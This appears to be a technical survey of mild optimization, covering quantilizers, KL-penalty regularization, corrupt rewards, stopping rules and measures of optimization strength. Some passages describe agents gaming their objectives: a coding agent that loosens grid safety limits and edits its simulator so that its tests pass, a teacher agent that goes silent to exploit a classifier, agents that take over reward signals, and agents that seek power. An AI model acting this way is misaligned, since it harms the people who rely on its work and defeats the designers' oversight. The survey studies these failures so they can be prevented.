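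Korbak and colleagues used this reading to explain why developers should want the penalty. Without it, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, so a model that could write many different texts ends up repeating a few. The penalty makes the target a whole distribution instead. This is a good argument about the quality of language models but a weaker one about safety, because the update treats the reward as sound evidence, and any error in the reward carries over into the distribution. The ideal agent in the AI Safety Camp report has beliefs about the true objective, whereas Korbak's distribution is over outputs and includes no estimate of how wrong the reward might be.

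### When the reward itself is corrupt

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is false in some situations, such as a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and yields the maximum reward. In the paper's model, each state of the world has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the agent sees only the observed one. The paper measures *regret*, or how much less true reward the agent gets than an agent that knew the true rewards from the start.

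Without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. Every possible world has a mirror world in which each true reward R becomes 1 − R and the corruption differs so that every observation stays the same. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the largest possible. For example, the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes.

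The researchers therefore assumed a known upper limit on the number of corrupt states. They also made the environment easy by assuming that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. For example, at least half the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of at least 1/2. Even then, Bayesian agents can fail almost completely, with worst-case regret per step as high as 1 − 1/N when N states may be corrupt. This holds for an agent that maximizes observed reward and, under nearly every prior, for one that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. The second agent ends up preferring whichever observed reward value it considers most trustworthy, but that value may belong to a corrupt state, and nothing the agent observes can correct the mistake.

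A quantilizing agent does much better under the same assumptions. It explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Let p be the fraction of states that are corrupt. At least a fraction 1 − δ of all states pass the threshold, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most p/(1 − δ). In the worst case a corrupt state yields nothing and any other yields δ, so the average true reward is at least

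δ × [1 − p/(1 − δ)].

This is highest at δ = 1 − √p, which limits regret per step to 1 − (1 − √p)². If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, regret is at most about 0.06. The limit rises to 0.19 at 1 percent and 0.53 at 10 percent.

The theorem doesn't contradict the case for Bayesian maximizing. A Bayesian agent still does best on average according to its own beliefs, whereas Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by how it does in the worst world that fits the assumptions. Randomizing helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximizer prefers, as in the boat race. If they were scattered at random, it would achieve nothing. The researchers compare randomizing to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, which is fast on most lists but slow on a few.

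It also matters whether the agent randomizes over actions or states. Suppose one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a single corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that randomizes over actions will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. *Soft-max*, which gives higher-valued actions exponentially more probability, randomizes in this way. In a one-step choice, it is the KL-penalized policy with a uniform base distribution over actions. A quantilizer that randomizes over the two states instead avoids the corrupt one half the time.

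Most environments don't let an agent collect high reward by standing still. The researchers extended the method to these environments by sampling among policies that earn their reward in separate states, but they describe this version as impractical. They recommend quantilizing only when an agent can't learn about a state's reward from elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen about the shower. An agent that can do this can overcome the corrupt observations if, for each state, it has either one trustworthy vantage point or more than twice as many vantage points as there are corrupt states. With such data, a Bayesian maximizer's regret per step falls to zero over time.

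### A rule for when to stop

Instead of choosing at random, an agent can improve the proxy step by step and stop before further gains reduce the true value. Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* with two goods, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y be at most 20, and neither good can fall below 0. The proxy counts only happiness. Starting from 3 of each, an agent can raise happiness to about 3.58 without reducing beauty, which lifts the true value from 6 to about 6.58. Resources are then used up, so any further increase in happiness requires giving up beauty. The proxy reaches its maximum of about 4.25 when no beauty is left, and the true value has by then fallen to the same figure.

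The harm depends on the starting point. Neth points out that if we start from 2 of each, full optimization of the same proxy raises the true value from 4 to 4.25, because beauty cannot fall any further. Neth uses this case to criticize an earlier theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which shows that true value must eventually fall if the neglected goods can fall low enough, but does not establish whether they can.

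Jacek Karwowski and colleagues turned this picture into a stopping rule in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. All achievable combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and every reward function is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy. While the policy is inside the solid, true reward also rises, provided the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. When the policy hits a face, it has to turn to slide along it, and true reward may start to fall. Each later turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, which explains why overoptimization becomes more likely as training goes on.

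Suppose the designers don't know the true reward but know that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. Once the path has turned more than 90° − θ away from the proxy, performance is falling under at least one candidate for the true reward, so training should stop. Equivalently, training stops when the proxy gained per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its original rate. With θ = 30°, that is half the original rate.

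In Neth's example, the angle between x and x + y is 45 degrees. The path turns by about 56 degrees at the point where resources run out, so the rule stops there, at a true value of 6.58, close to the best achievable 6.64. If beauty mattered only a tenth as much as happiness, and the designers still knew only that the angle was at most 45 degrees, the rule would stop at the same point, with a true value of 3.88, though continuing could have raised it to 4.27.

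Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and recommend the rule when preventing overoptimization matters much more than performance. Calculating the frequencies and the angle also takes a lot of compute. The researchers suggest alternating between training and collecting more data about the reward, which would tighten the bound on the angle and let training continue.

John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true value everywhere, maximizing it loses at most 2ε. Real failures happen because the proxy breaks down entirely in new conditions, as when the British in India paid for dead snakes and people began to farm them. One of the researchers replied that the angle they use to compare rewards weights all states and actions equally, including those that ordinary behaviour never reaches. Two rewards can therefore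 agree almost perfectly on familiar behaviour and still be far apart in angle. This means the theory does cover cases like the snake farms, but its premise is very demanding, because designers can't bound the angle without knowing how the proxy behaves in conditions they have never seen.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where a proxy breaks down. The stopping rule is compatible with this because it finds only the last point that is provably safe given θ. If designers cannot bound θ below 90 degrees, the rule gives them no reason to start optimizing the proxy.

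### Whether capable learners would need a limit

In *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* (2023), Roger Dearnaley argued that the systems people worry about most would handle these problems themselves. He was writing about *value learners*, AI systems that keep learning what people want and act on their current understanding of it. To do scientific research, such a system must weigh rival hypotheses, notice when a model is leaving the range where it works, and correct for the optimizer's curse. A system without these skills will be bad at science, which limits how dangerous it can be, while one that has them will also apply them to its model of human values. Dearnaley later said that mild optimization should therefore become less necessary as value learners become more capable.

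His alternative to a fixed limit is pessimism about *Knightian uncertainty*, which is uncertainty that nobody can reliably express as probabilities. The system considers a range of prior beliefs, updates all of them on the evidence, and judges each plan by the less favourable results. As a rough rule, he later suggested subtracting five standard deviations from the estimated value. A strange plan with an estimate of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 then scores −50 and loses to a familiar plan with an estimate of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, which scores 5. If a safe experiment confirms the estimate of 50 and cuts its standard deviation to 5, the strange plan scores 25 and wins. A quantilizer with a fixed q and base distribution would be no more likely to choose the strange plan after the experiment than before it.

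This is still a way of holding back, so the dispute is mainly about whether the designers or the system should decide how much. Dearnaley's case for the system is strong where the system can run experiments and see the results. It is weaker for cases like the one Everitt and colleagues describe, in which a Bayesian agent reasons correctly and still fails because it gets no independent evidence about which rewards are false. Skill at physics doesn't supply that evidence, so much depends on whether people can keep giving the system honest feedback about what they want. Dearnaley doesn't extend his argument to systems with a fixed, human-written objective, for which he predicts disaster. He also concedes that a system might master the hard sciences before it understands people well, but he expects a value learner in that position to recognize the gap and fix it first.

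| Argument | What it assumes is known | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian correction of the optimizer's curse | The right prior over true values and proxy errors | Maximize the corrected estimate |
| Worst-case hidden harm | A base distribution and a cap on the average hidden harm under it | Quantilize, with q set by the cap |
| Limit from learning theory | A generalization bound on a learned model of true value | Usually quantilize, sometimes dropping the noisiest top scores |
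| KL penalty as a hedge | That reward errors stay within a budget set by β | Multiply base probability by exp(reward/β) |
| KL penalty as Bayesian updating | That the base distribution is a sound prior and the reward is sound evidence | Multiply base probability by exp(reward/β) |
| Corrupt reward channel | A cap on the number of corrupt states, and that good states are common | Choose at random among states above a reward threshold |
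| Stopping rule | The largest possible angle between proxy and true reward | Stop once some possible true reward would fall |
| Capable value learner | That the system can recognize its own ignorance of human values and reduce it | Pessimism that eases as the system learns, with no fixed limit |

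## Proofs of what regularization cannot guarantee

A regularized system optimizes a proxy while a penalty or cap keeps it close to a base distribution. Several proofs show that a system can obey such a limit exactly and still fail to do what its designers want. Some failures come from how the limit measures distance, others from the base distribution or the proxy.

### What a KL budget permits

Because KL divergence is only an average, a policy can spend most of its allowance on one rare event, which a quantilizer's cap on each density ratio does not allow. Suppose the base distribution gives an event probability p. A new policy raises this to α and leaves the relative chances of everything else unchanged, which is the cheapest way to do it. The KL divergence is then

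α log(α/p) + (1 − α) log[(1 − α)/(1 − p)].

Best-of-1000 sampling departs from its base model by 5.9 nats, according to the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. If p is one in a million, a budget of 5.9 nats lets α reach about 48 percent. But best-of-1000 itself can pick the event only if it is among the thousand draws, which happens about once in a thousand tries.

| Base probability of the event | Highest probability under a 5.9-nat budget | Highest probability under best-of-1000 |
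|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 90% | 63% |
| One in a million | 48% | 0.1% |
| One in a trillion | 23% | one in a billion |

A quantilizer with a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the base distribution has a q of about 0.0027. It can make an event at most 370 times more likely, so the probability of the one-in-a-million event rises to at most about one in 2,700. Two policies with the same KL divergence can therefore differ more than a thousandfold in their chance of disaster.

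To keep the probability of that event to one in a thousand with a KL budget alone, designers would have to cut the budget to 0.0059 nats. The new policy could then shift at most about 5 percent of its total probability from some outputs to others, so it would hardly differ from the base model.

These figures are worst cases. An optimizer uses its budget where it gains the most proxy reward per nat, so it will pursue a rare event only if that event's proxy reward is extremely high.

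### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. It proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model and has a finite average, then for any target reward and any limit on KL divergence from the base model, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

The proof constructs the policy by choosing a high reward level t and setting the probability of outputs that score above t to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average reward, whatever t is. The KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the density ratio. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises.

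Suppose c is 10 and the base chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. At t = 1,000, the policy raises that chance from one in a billion to one in a hundred, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the policy produces such a reward only once in 100,000 outputs, and the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the tail is exponential, so that the base chance is e^(−t), the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either level. With a normal distribution, the required divergence rises with t.

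This policy barely raises the true value. Kwa and colleagues also prove that a tiny KL divergence can change the average of a light-tailed quantity only slightly. If the true value is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true value stays near the base model's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though the theorem implies only that the policy is useless, not that it is harmful. The result applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and any reweighting of finished texts can be produced by some choice of next-word probabilities.

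If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

The same division applies to quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues analyse an agent that keeps only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, which amounts to quantilizing by rejection sampling. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value of the kept outputs falls back to the base average as the threshold rises. A very high score then nearly always results from a very large error, so it carries almost no information about true value.

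For example, suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one output in a thousand receives 20 undeserved points.

| Threshold | Resulting q | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.10% | about 0 |

Taylor's bound on expected harm holds in every row, but it doesn't ensure that a quantilizer with a small q is any better than its base distribution.

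Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the results looked close to a normal distribution and therefore light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1 percent of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, despite diverging from the Llama model by 13.35 nats.

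This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered very few of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light tails alone are also not enough. Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall under optimization, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that error and true value are not independent in practice. They give a case where the proxy is unbiased at every level of true value and its errors are light-tailed, but only mediocre outputs have any error. The highest proxy scores then come from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, and the average true value falls back to zero.

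The theorem also doesn't determine which policy training will find. With a fixed penalty, Kwa and colleagues expect reward and KL divergence to grow together, and true value may grow with them. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence near a target, as OpenAI did in 2019. Once the average reward is large, such a system can reduce its divergence more by letting ordinary answers get worse than by exploiting errors less often. This argument is informal and relies on a toy model.

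The simplest repair is to bound the reward. The optimal policy under a KL penalty weights each base probability by exp(reward/β), a formula given in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If all rewards lie between a minimum and a maximum, that policy's density ratio to the base cannot exceed exp[(maximum − minimum)/β]. The penalty then provides the same kind of cap as a quantilizer, at least for a system that has reached the optimal policy.

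In the stock-trading example, the crash scores 1,000 and nothing else scores more than 10. With those scores, a KL penalty of any strength produces an agent that does worse than the human trader, whose expected true value is 3.35. At β = 100, the agent's expected true value is about −2,080. If the designers cap every score at 10 and set β = 1, it rises to about 8.8, because the agent no longer prefers a crash to an ordinary trade on a price gap.

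Bounding the reward by clipping it can introduce a new error into the proxy when the true objective is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues use the example of stock trading, since financial returns are known to have heavy tails. An agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

Designers can also limit the density ratio directly. The policy in the first example above made high scores ten million times more likely, which any reasonable cap would forbid. A less strict option is to limit the average of the squared density ratio under the base distribution. If this limit is just high enough to allow best-of-1000, it keeps the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 2 percent, far below the 48 percent that a KL limit allows. Limiting this average also limits how much reward a policy can gain from errors, provided their variance under the base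 distribution is finite.

### A base distribution that only imitates

These limits all take the base distribution as given. For a language model, that distribution is a learned imitation of what people write, and an imitator that is unsure what people would do must assign some probability to things they would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how an optimizer can exploit that probability.

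The proofs start from the fact that KL divergence doesn't behave like ordinary distance. Suppose people never press a certain button, and the imitator gives pressing it a 1 percent chance. The people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes presses the button and they never do. Training an imitator well keeps the people's divergence from it small, but safety depends on the agent's divergence from the people.

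The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a formal model of prediction that no computer can run. The imitator considers every program that could explain its demonstrations and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that predicts the demonstrators, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts the actions of an agent that pursues high reward. No amount of past data can distinguish the two programs.

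The twin's weight halves with each extra bit in its program. If the switch takes 20 bits, the twins together keep about a millionth of the imitator's weight. An agent can then wait for the new event and pursue reward for the rest of its lifetime, with a one-time penalty of about 14 nats. The number of extra bits depends mainly on how briefly the event and the agent's goal can be described, and the goal can be described very briefly as "add up the rewards".

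More demonstrations hardly help. They only make the simplest unprecedented event more complex, in the sense that it takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that some policy earns near-maximal reward while incurring only a small regularization penalty. That policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires something unsafe, such as taking control of the reward signal, and the agent can work out how to do it. Cohen and colleagues find both assumptions plausible for advanced systems but don't prove them.

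They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when a small classifier judged the student's replies to have positive sentiment. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the agent's base distribution. The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't tune it, because the agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a high-scoring strategy or never began to learn. So they gave each agent a hard budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

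With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get an empty reply, which the classifier rated as neutral, worth 0.5 out of 1. The agent used most of this budget in the first few turns, since after several empty lines Mixtral assigned a higher probability to more of them. With 10 nats, the agent also shifted toward silence, but less completely. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty turns were about as frequent or more frequent, even though the divergence per token was lower. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 rated the untrained teacher above the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time and above the 10-nat agent 85 percent of the time.

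Cohen and colleagues argue that the people who produced the training data would almost never act this way. A limit of 10 nats should rule out any behaviour found in fewer than about one conversation in 22,000, and they doubt that a teacher repeatedly responds to a student with silence in even that many real conversations. The agent's behaviour was therefore probably more than 10 nats from the people's, though it stayed within 10 nats of the model's. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch to simple behaviour with little KL divergence. It doesn't test whether the highest-reward policies are simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

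The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. As long as the true demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so an agent that stays within a KL budget of the imitator also stays within that budget of the demonstrator. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help.

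The proof guarantees that the demonstrator stays in the set with high probability, and the need for help declines over time. But nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator when the paper appeared. Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to endorse even the obvious approximation, a collection of separately trained models, in settings where a catastrophe is possible. They also concede that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

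A cap on the density ratio would also help here if it covers the agent's whole lifetime. If the twins have a millionth of the weight, best-of-1000 sampling over entire lifetimes would follow them at most one time in a thousand, while a KL budget of 5.9 nats would allow following them nearly half the time. A separate cap on each decision is much weaker, because the allowed ratios multiply across decisions.

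### Seeking power without maximizing

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that a system can have reason to seek power even if it doesn't maximize. The paper calls a way of making decisions *retargetable* if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

In their Pac-Man example, turning left leads to death by a ghost, while turning right leads to a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximizer survives in four of the six, because there are two ways to survive and one way to die. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in two of the six and survives half the time in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive.

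The general theorem turns this into a counting rule. Suppose each goal that makes the agent favour set A can be rearranged into n goals that make it favour set B, with no goal counted twice. Then, among the rearrangements of any goal, those that make the agent favour B outnumber those that make it favour A by at least n to 1. Keeping options open gives an agent access to a larger set of outcomes, so most goals make the agent favour keeping them open. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for maximizers, satisficers, soft-max agents, agents that take the best of k random draws, and quantilizers. In the Pac-Man example, a quantilizer with q = 2/3 behaves exactly like the satisficer.

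The proof for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution, which gives every available option the same probability, but Taylor's proposal depends on one that is far from uniform. Suppose an assistant can finish a job in one way with the access it has, or in 99 ways that require more access. A maximizer with an arbitrary goal will choose a route that requires more access in about 99 cases out of 100. If the base distribution is the behavior of a careful human who takes one of those 99 routes only once in 10,000 jobs, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes them at most 1 percent of the time, whatever its goal. The theorem is therefore a reason to worry about quantilizers with a carelessly chosen base distribution more than about quantilizers in general.

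The counting rule also treats all rearrangements of a goal alike, but designers choose goals deliberately. Turner and Tadepalli state that their results don't prove that anyone will build a power-seeking AI. They also state that the concern doesn't apply to decisions that nobody can retarget.

Systems that fall under that exception are less useful, because much of a system's usefulness comes from being retargetable. The researchers compare algorithms that play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An older one, DQN, never leaves the first room, so changing the rewards for the game's items can't redirect it to outcomes it never discovers. The researchers expect better training methods to be more retargetable. A base distribution that blocks unwanted routes for every goal also blocks unusual routes that some goals would need.

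### How good a proxy would have to be

Designers would not need to limit optimization if they had a proxy that was safe to optimize. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., 2022) formalizes this idea. A proxy is *hackable*, for a given set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. When the set contains all policies, including randomized ones, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant.

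The reason is that each reward function is a direction in a space of action frequencies, as in the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues. Unless two reward functions point in the same direction, some small step increases one reward and decreases the other.

This rules out a proxy that is safe under every possible change, but it doesn't rule out mild optimization. The harmful step exists, but an optimizer may not take it, and the stopping rule is designed to halt the optimizer before it does. Skalse and colleagues also show that useful proxies that cannot be hacked always exist when the set of policies is finite.

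Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a proxy must convey about the true objective before a very capable agent can safely maximize the proxy. Their agent knows its environment perfectly, and its reward depends only on outcomes. They compare this agent with two baselines. The first is an agent with no information about the world, which does little harm, like a robot that falls over because its network is untrained. The second is a highly competent agent that maximizes an arbitrary goal and may rearrange the world to suit it. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between these two baselines.

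One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and edits the simulator so that its code still passes, neither of which an incompetent agent could do.

The main theorem gives a lower limit on the information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward:

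information ≥ (1/a) × D.

Here a is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins. The first lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold, and the second with probability slightly above the value achieved by maximizing an arbitrary goal.

A simple case shows where 1/a comes from. The outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, and the designers must write the proxy before anyone knows which one. The agent then picks the outcome in the attainable group that the proxy rates highest. To be reliably safe, the proxy must rate a safe outcome highest in nearly every group, so it must contain information about nearly all of them.

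Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem gives a figure that large only under an extreme assumption. If the threshold is 0.5 and the second coin's probability is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If *a* is one in a billion, the total is about half a gigabyte, far less than the text a large language model trains on. For D to reach a terabyte, the second coin's probability would need trillions of zeros after the decimal point. Identifying *some* safe outcome takes far less information than describing a particular one, unless safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

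The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, and argue that the requirement can stay just as large. People's values seem more regular than either assumption allows, so the result is better evidence that a fixed proxy can fail under perfect optimization than that it must fail.

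Real systems also don't maximize perfectly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* gives three reasons why a trained model falls short of its objective: the network can't represent the ideal policy, the training data are only a sample, and training stops, often deliberately, before it finds the best solution. The paper treats all three as additional error, not as protection, and still calls for a limit on optimization.

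Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitable limit on optimization exists, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". They start from the best policies an uninformed designer could choose and let the agent move away from them under a KL penalty. If some of those policies are really better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, some proxy containing no more than that amount beats the starting point when optimized at the right strength. So even a very crude proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't optimize it too hard.

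The theorem doesn't give designers a way to find the right strength. For a KL-penalized agent, a little more pressure raises the expected true value exactly when the proxy and the true value are positively correlated among the policies the agent currently chooses. Designers can estimate this by asking people to judge a sample, but the estimate will miss rare disasters. In the stock-trading example, the crash makes the correlation negative from the start. If designers sampled a thousand of the human trader's actions, then 999 times out of 1,000 the sample would contain no crash and show perfect agreement between profit and true value.

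The best response to the theorem is to stop using a fixed proxy. Marklund and colleagues recommend studying agents that keep learning what people want by getting feedback on their behaviour and asking about outcomes they are unsure of. Such an agent needs information only about the situations it meets, not every situation it might have met. In the trading example, the agent would need to ask only whether it is allowed to cause a crash, but it would have to ask before acting.

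## Attempts to define optimization strength without a base distribution

The fraction q and KL divergence both measure departure from a base distribution, so neither means much until someone has chosen that distribution. A language model with zero KL divergence from its reference policy may still pursue a proxy very hard, because earlier training may have taught the reference policy to do so. KL divergence is a good enough measure of optimization strength in experiments where every run starts from the same model. But an agent in circumstances no human has faced may have no trustworthy base distribution.

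A measure of optimization strength that didn't depend on a base distribution would let designers set an agent's mildness once and keep the setting across tasks. (Aspirations make such a measure unnecessary by limiting the result instead.) Arbital lists such a setting among the things designers should want and adds that it should be stable, so that a mild agent could build another AI only if that AI was equally mild. There are five main candidates for the measure, most of them developed for other purposes, and each needs its own reference point.

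### Counting the outcomes at least as good

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks all possible outcomes by an agent's preferences and asks what fraction of them are at least as good as the one that happened. The smaller the fraction, the greater the optimization power:

optimization power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good).

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes has exerted log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimization.

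Simple counting gives every outcome the same weight. The stock-trading example shows how much depends on that choice.

| Action | Bits if all five actions count equally | Bits under the human trader's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hold cash | 0 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Research and pick shares | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Trade on a brief price gap | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Cause a crash | 2.3 | 19.9 |

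With equal weights, the crash scores only one bit more than an ordinary trade. If we listed 1,000 different crashes, all equally profitable, each would score 0.006 bits, because nearly everything on the list would be a crash. The crash looks extreme only when we use the human trader's probabilities, which are the base distribution, as the weights.

Yudkowsky defines the measure relative to the probabilities outcomes would have without optimization, and he offers it as an ideal because it can't be calculated exactly for most real problems. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding this default distribution is the entire problem. Getting a taco is much easier in Berkeley than in a desert, so anyone measuring the achievement must already know how hard it was. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) compares a system's progress up the ranking of outcomes with its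 default behaviour, which someone also has to specify.

If designers had weights they trusted, they could cap the number of bits. A trading agent limited to 10 bits would never cause the crash. But it would also pass up any excellent trade that humans find less than about once in a thousand tries, and it could still choose a rare disaster whose profit was middling.

Bits also don't measure value. A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) imagines a problem where half of all solutions score at least 0.99 out of 1. One bit is enough to get such a solution, and another 100 bits can add at most 0.01. Attempts to include utility in the measure have had problems because utility has no natural unit or zero. With a conversion based on work by John Wentworth, doubling every utility doubles the bits, even though the preferences are the same. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also tries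 measuring utility from the worst outcome upward, but then adding a disaster that has no chance of happening can change the score.

### Recovering from disturbances

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system without using probabilities, as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls back to the bottom after a push, but a satellite doesn't, because a push leaves it in a new orbit. Adding a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom makes the system a stronger optimizer, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier.

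Daniel Filan had pointed out that some definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimizer, because it keeps water in a tiny fraction of the places where it could be. Flint's definition excludes the cap, because the water starts in the target set and doesn't return if it escapes.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by reducing (x² − 2)² in small steps. Each step replaces the estimate x with

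x − 0.004x(x² − 2).

Starting from 1, the estimate climbs to 1.414. If someone overwrites it with 10 while the program is running, the next step brings it down to 6.08, and it still ends at 1.414. The basin is smaller than the one Flint describes, which contains every number the computer can store. Overwriting the estimate with −1 sends it to −1.414, and from any number above about 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last.

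The program would recover every time if a tester tried replacement values between 0 and 15, but only half the time with values between −15 and 15. A robustness score therefore depends on which disturbances the tester tries and how often, which amounts to a probability distribution over disturbances.

Low robustness is also a poor target for designers. An assistant that stops painting a car pink as soon as it rains is useless, but one that keeps painting after its operator tells it to stop is dangerous. Designers therefore need a list of which disturbances should stop the assistant and which should not, rather than a single robustness score.

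A later review of Flint's essay pointed out that mathematicians already call such target sets attractors, and that the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without a learning requirement, pandemics and runaway global warming also count as optimizing systems, though they call for very different remedies.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

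MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in crediting a system with a goal when doing so helps us predict what it does. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, uses a family of imaginary agents that achieve the goal to different degrees and are otherwise as random as possible. The calculation finds the imaginary agent that best predicts the real system's choices and compares it with a uniform guess:

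goal-directedness = average log probability under the best-fitting agent − average log probability under a uniform guess.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and moves toward a piece of cheese 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting agent does the same, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. A uniform guess gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score doesn't depend on whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it.

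Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, which removes one problem with utility-based bits. Researchers can also search over a class of possible goals, so they don't need to know the goal in advance.

But the uniform guess is a base distribution. When the best-fitting agent matches the behaviour exactly, the score is the KL divergence from uniform choice, so it depends on how we list the options. If the mouse had nine ways of moving away from the cheese instead of one, a uniform guess would give the cheese a probability of only 10 percent, and the same mouse, still choosing the cheese 80 percent of the time, would score 1.36.

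Uniform choice isn't safe either, as the trading example shows.

| Trader | Goal-directedness with respect to profit | Chance of causing a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Picks uniformly among the five actions | 0 | 1 in 5 |
| Quantilizer (q = 0.1) | 0.20 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Human | 0.34 | 1 in a million |
| Maximizer | 1.61 | certain |

The uniform trader makes an average profit of about 204 because of its frequent crashes. Compared with it, the human and the quantilizer both appear to avoid profit. Training an agent to lower this score would therefore teach it to act at random.

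MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they let more squares count as the goal, the optimal agent's score fell, because reaching the goal became weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. When they searched over possible goals instead, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal than the real one explained this behaviour better.

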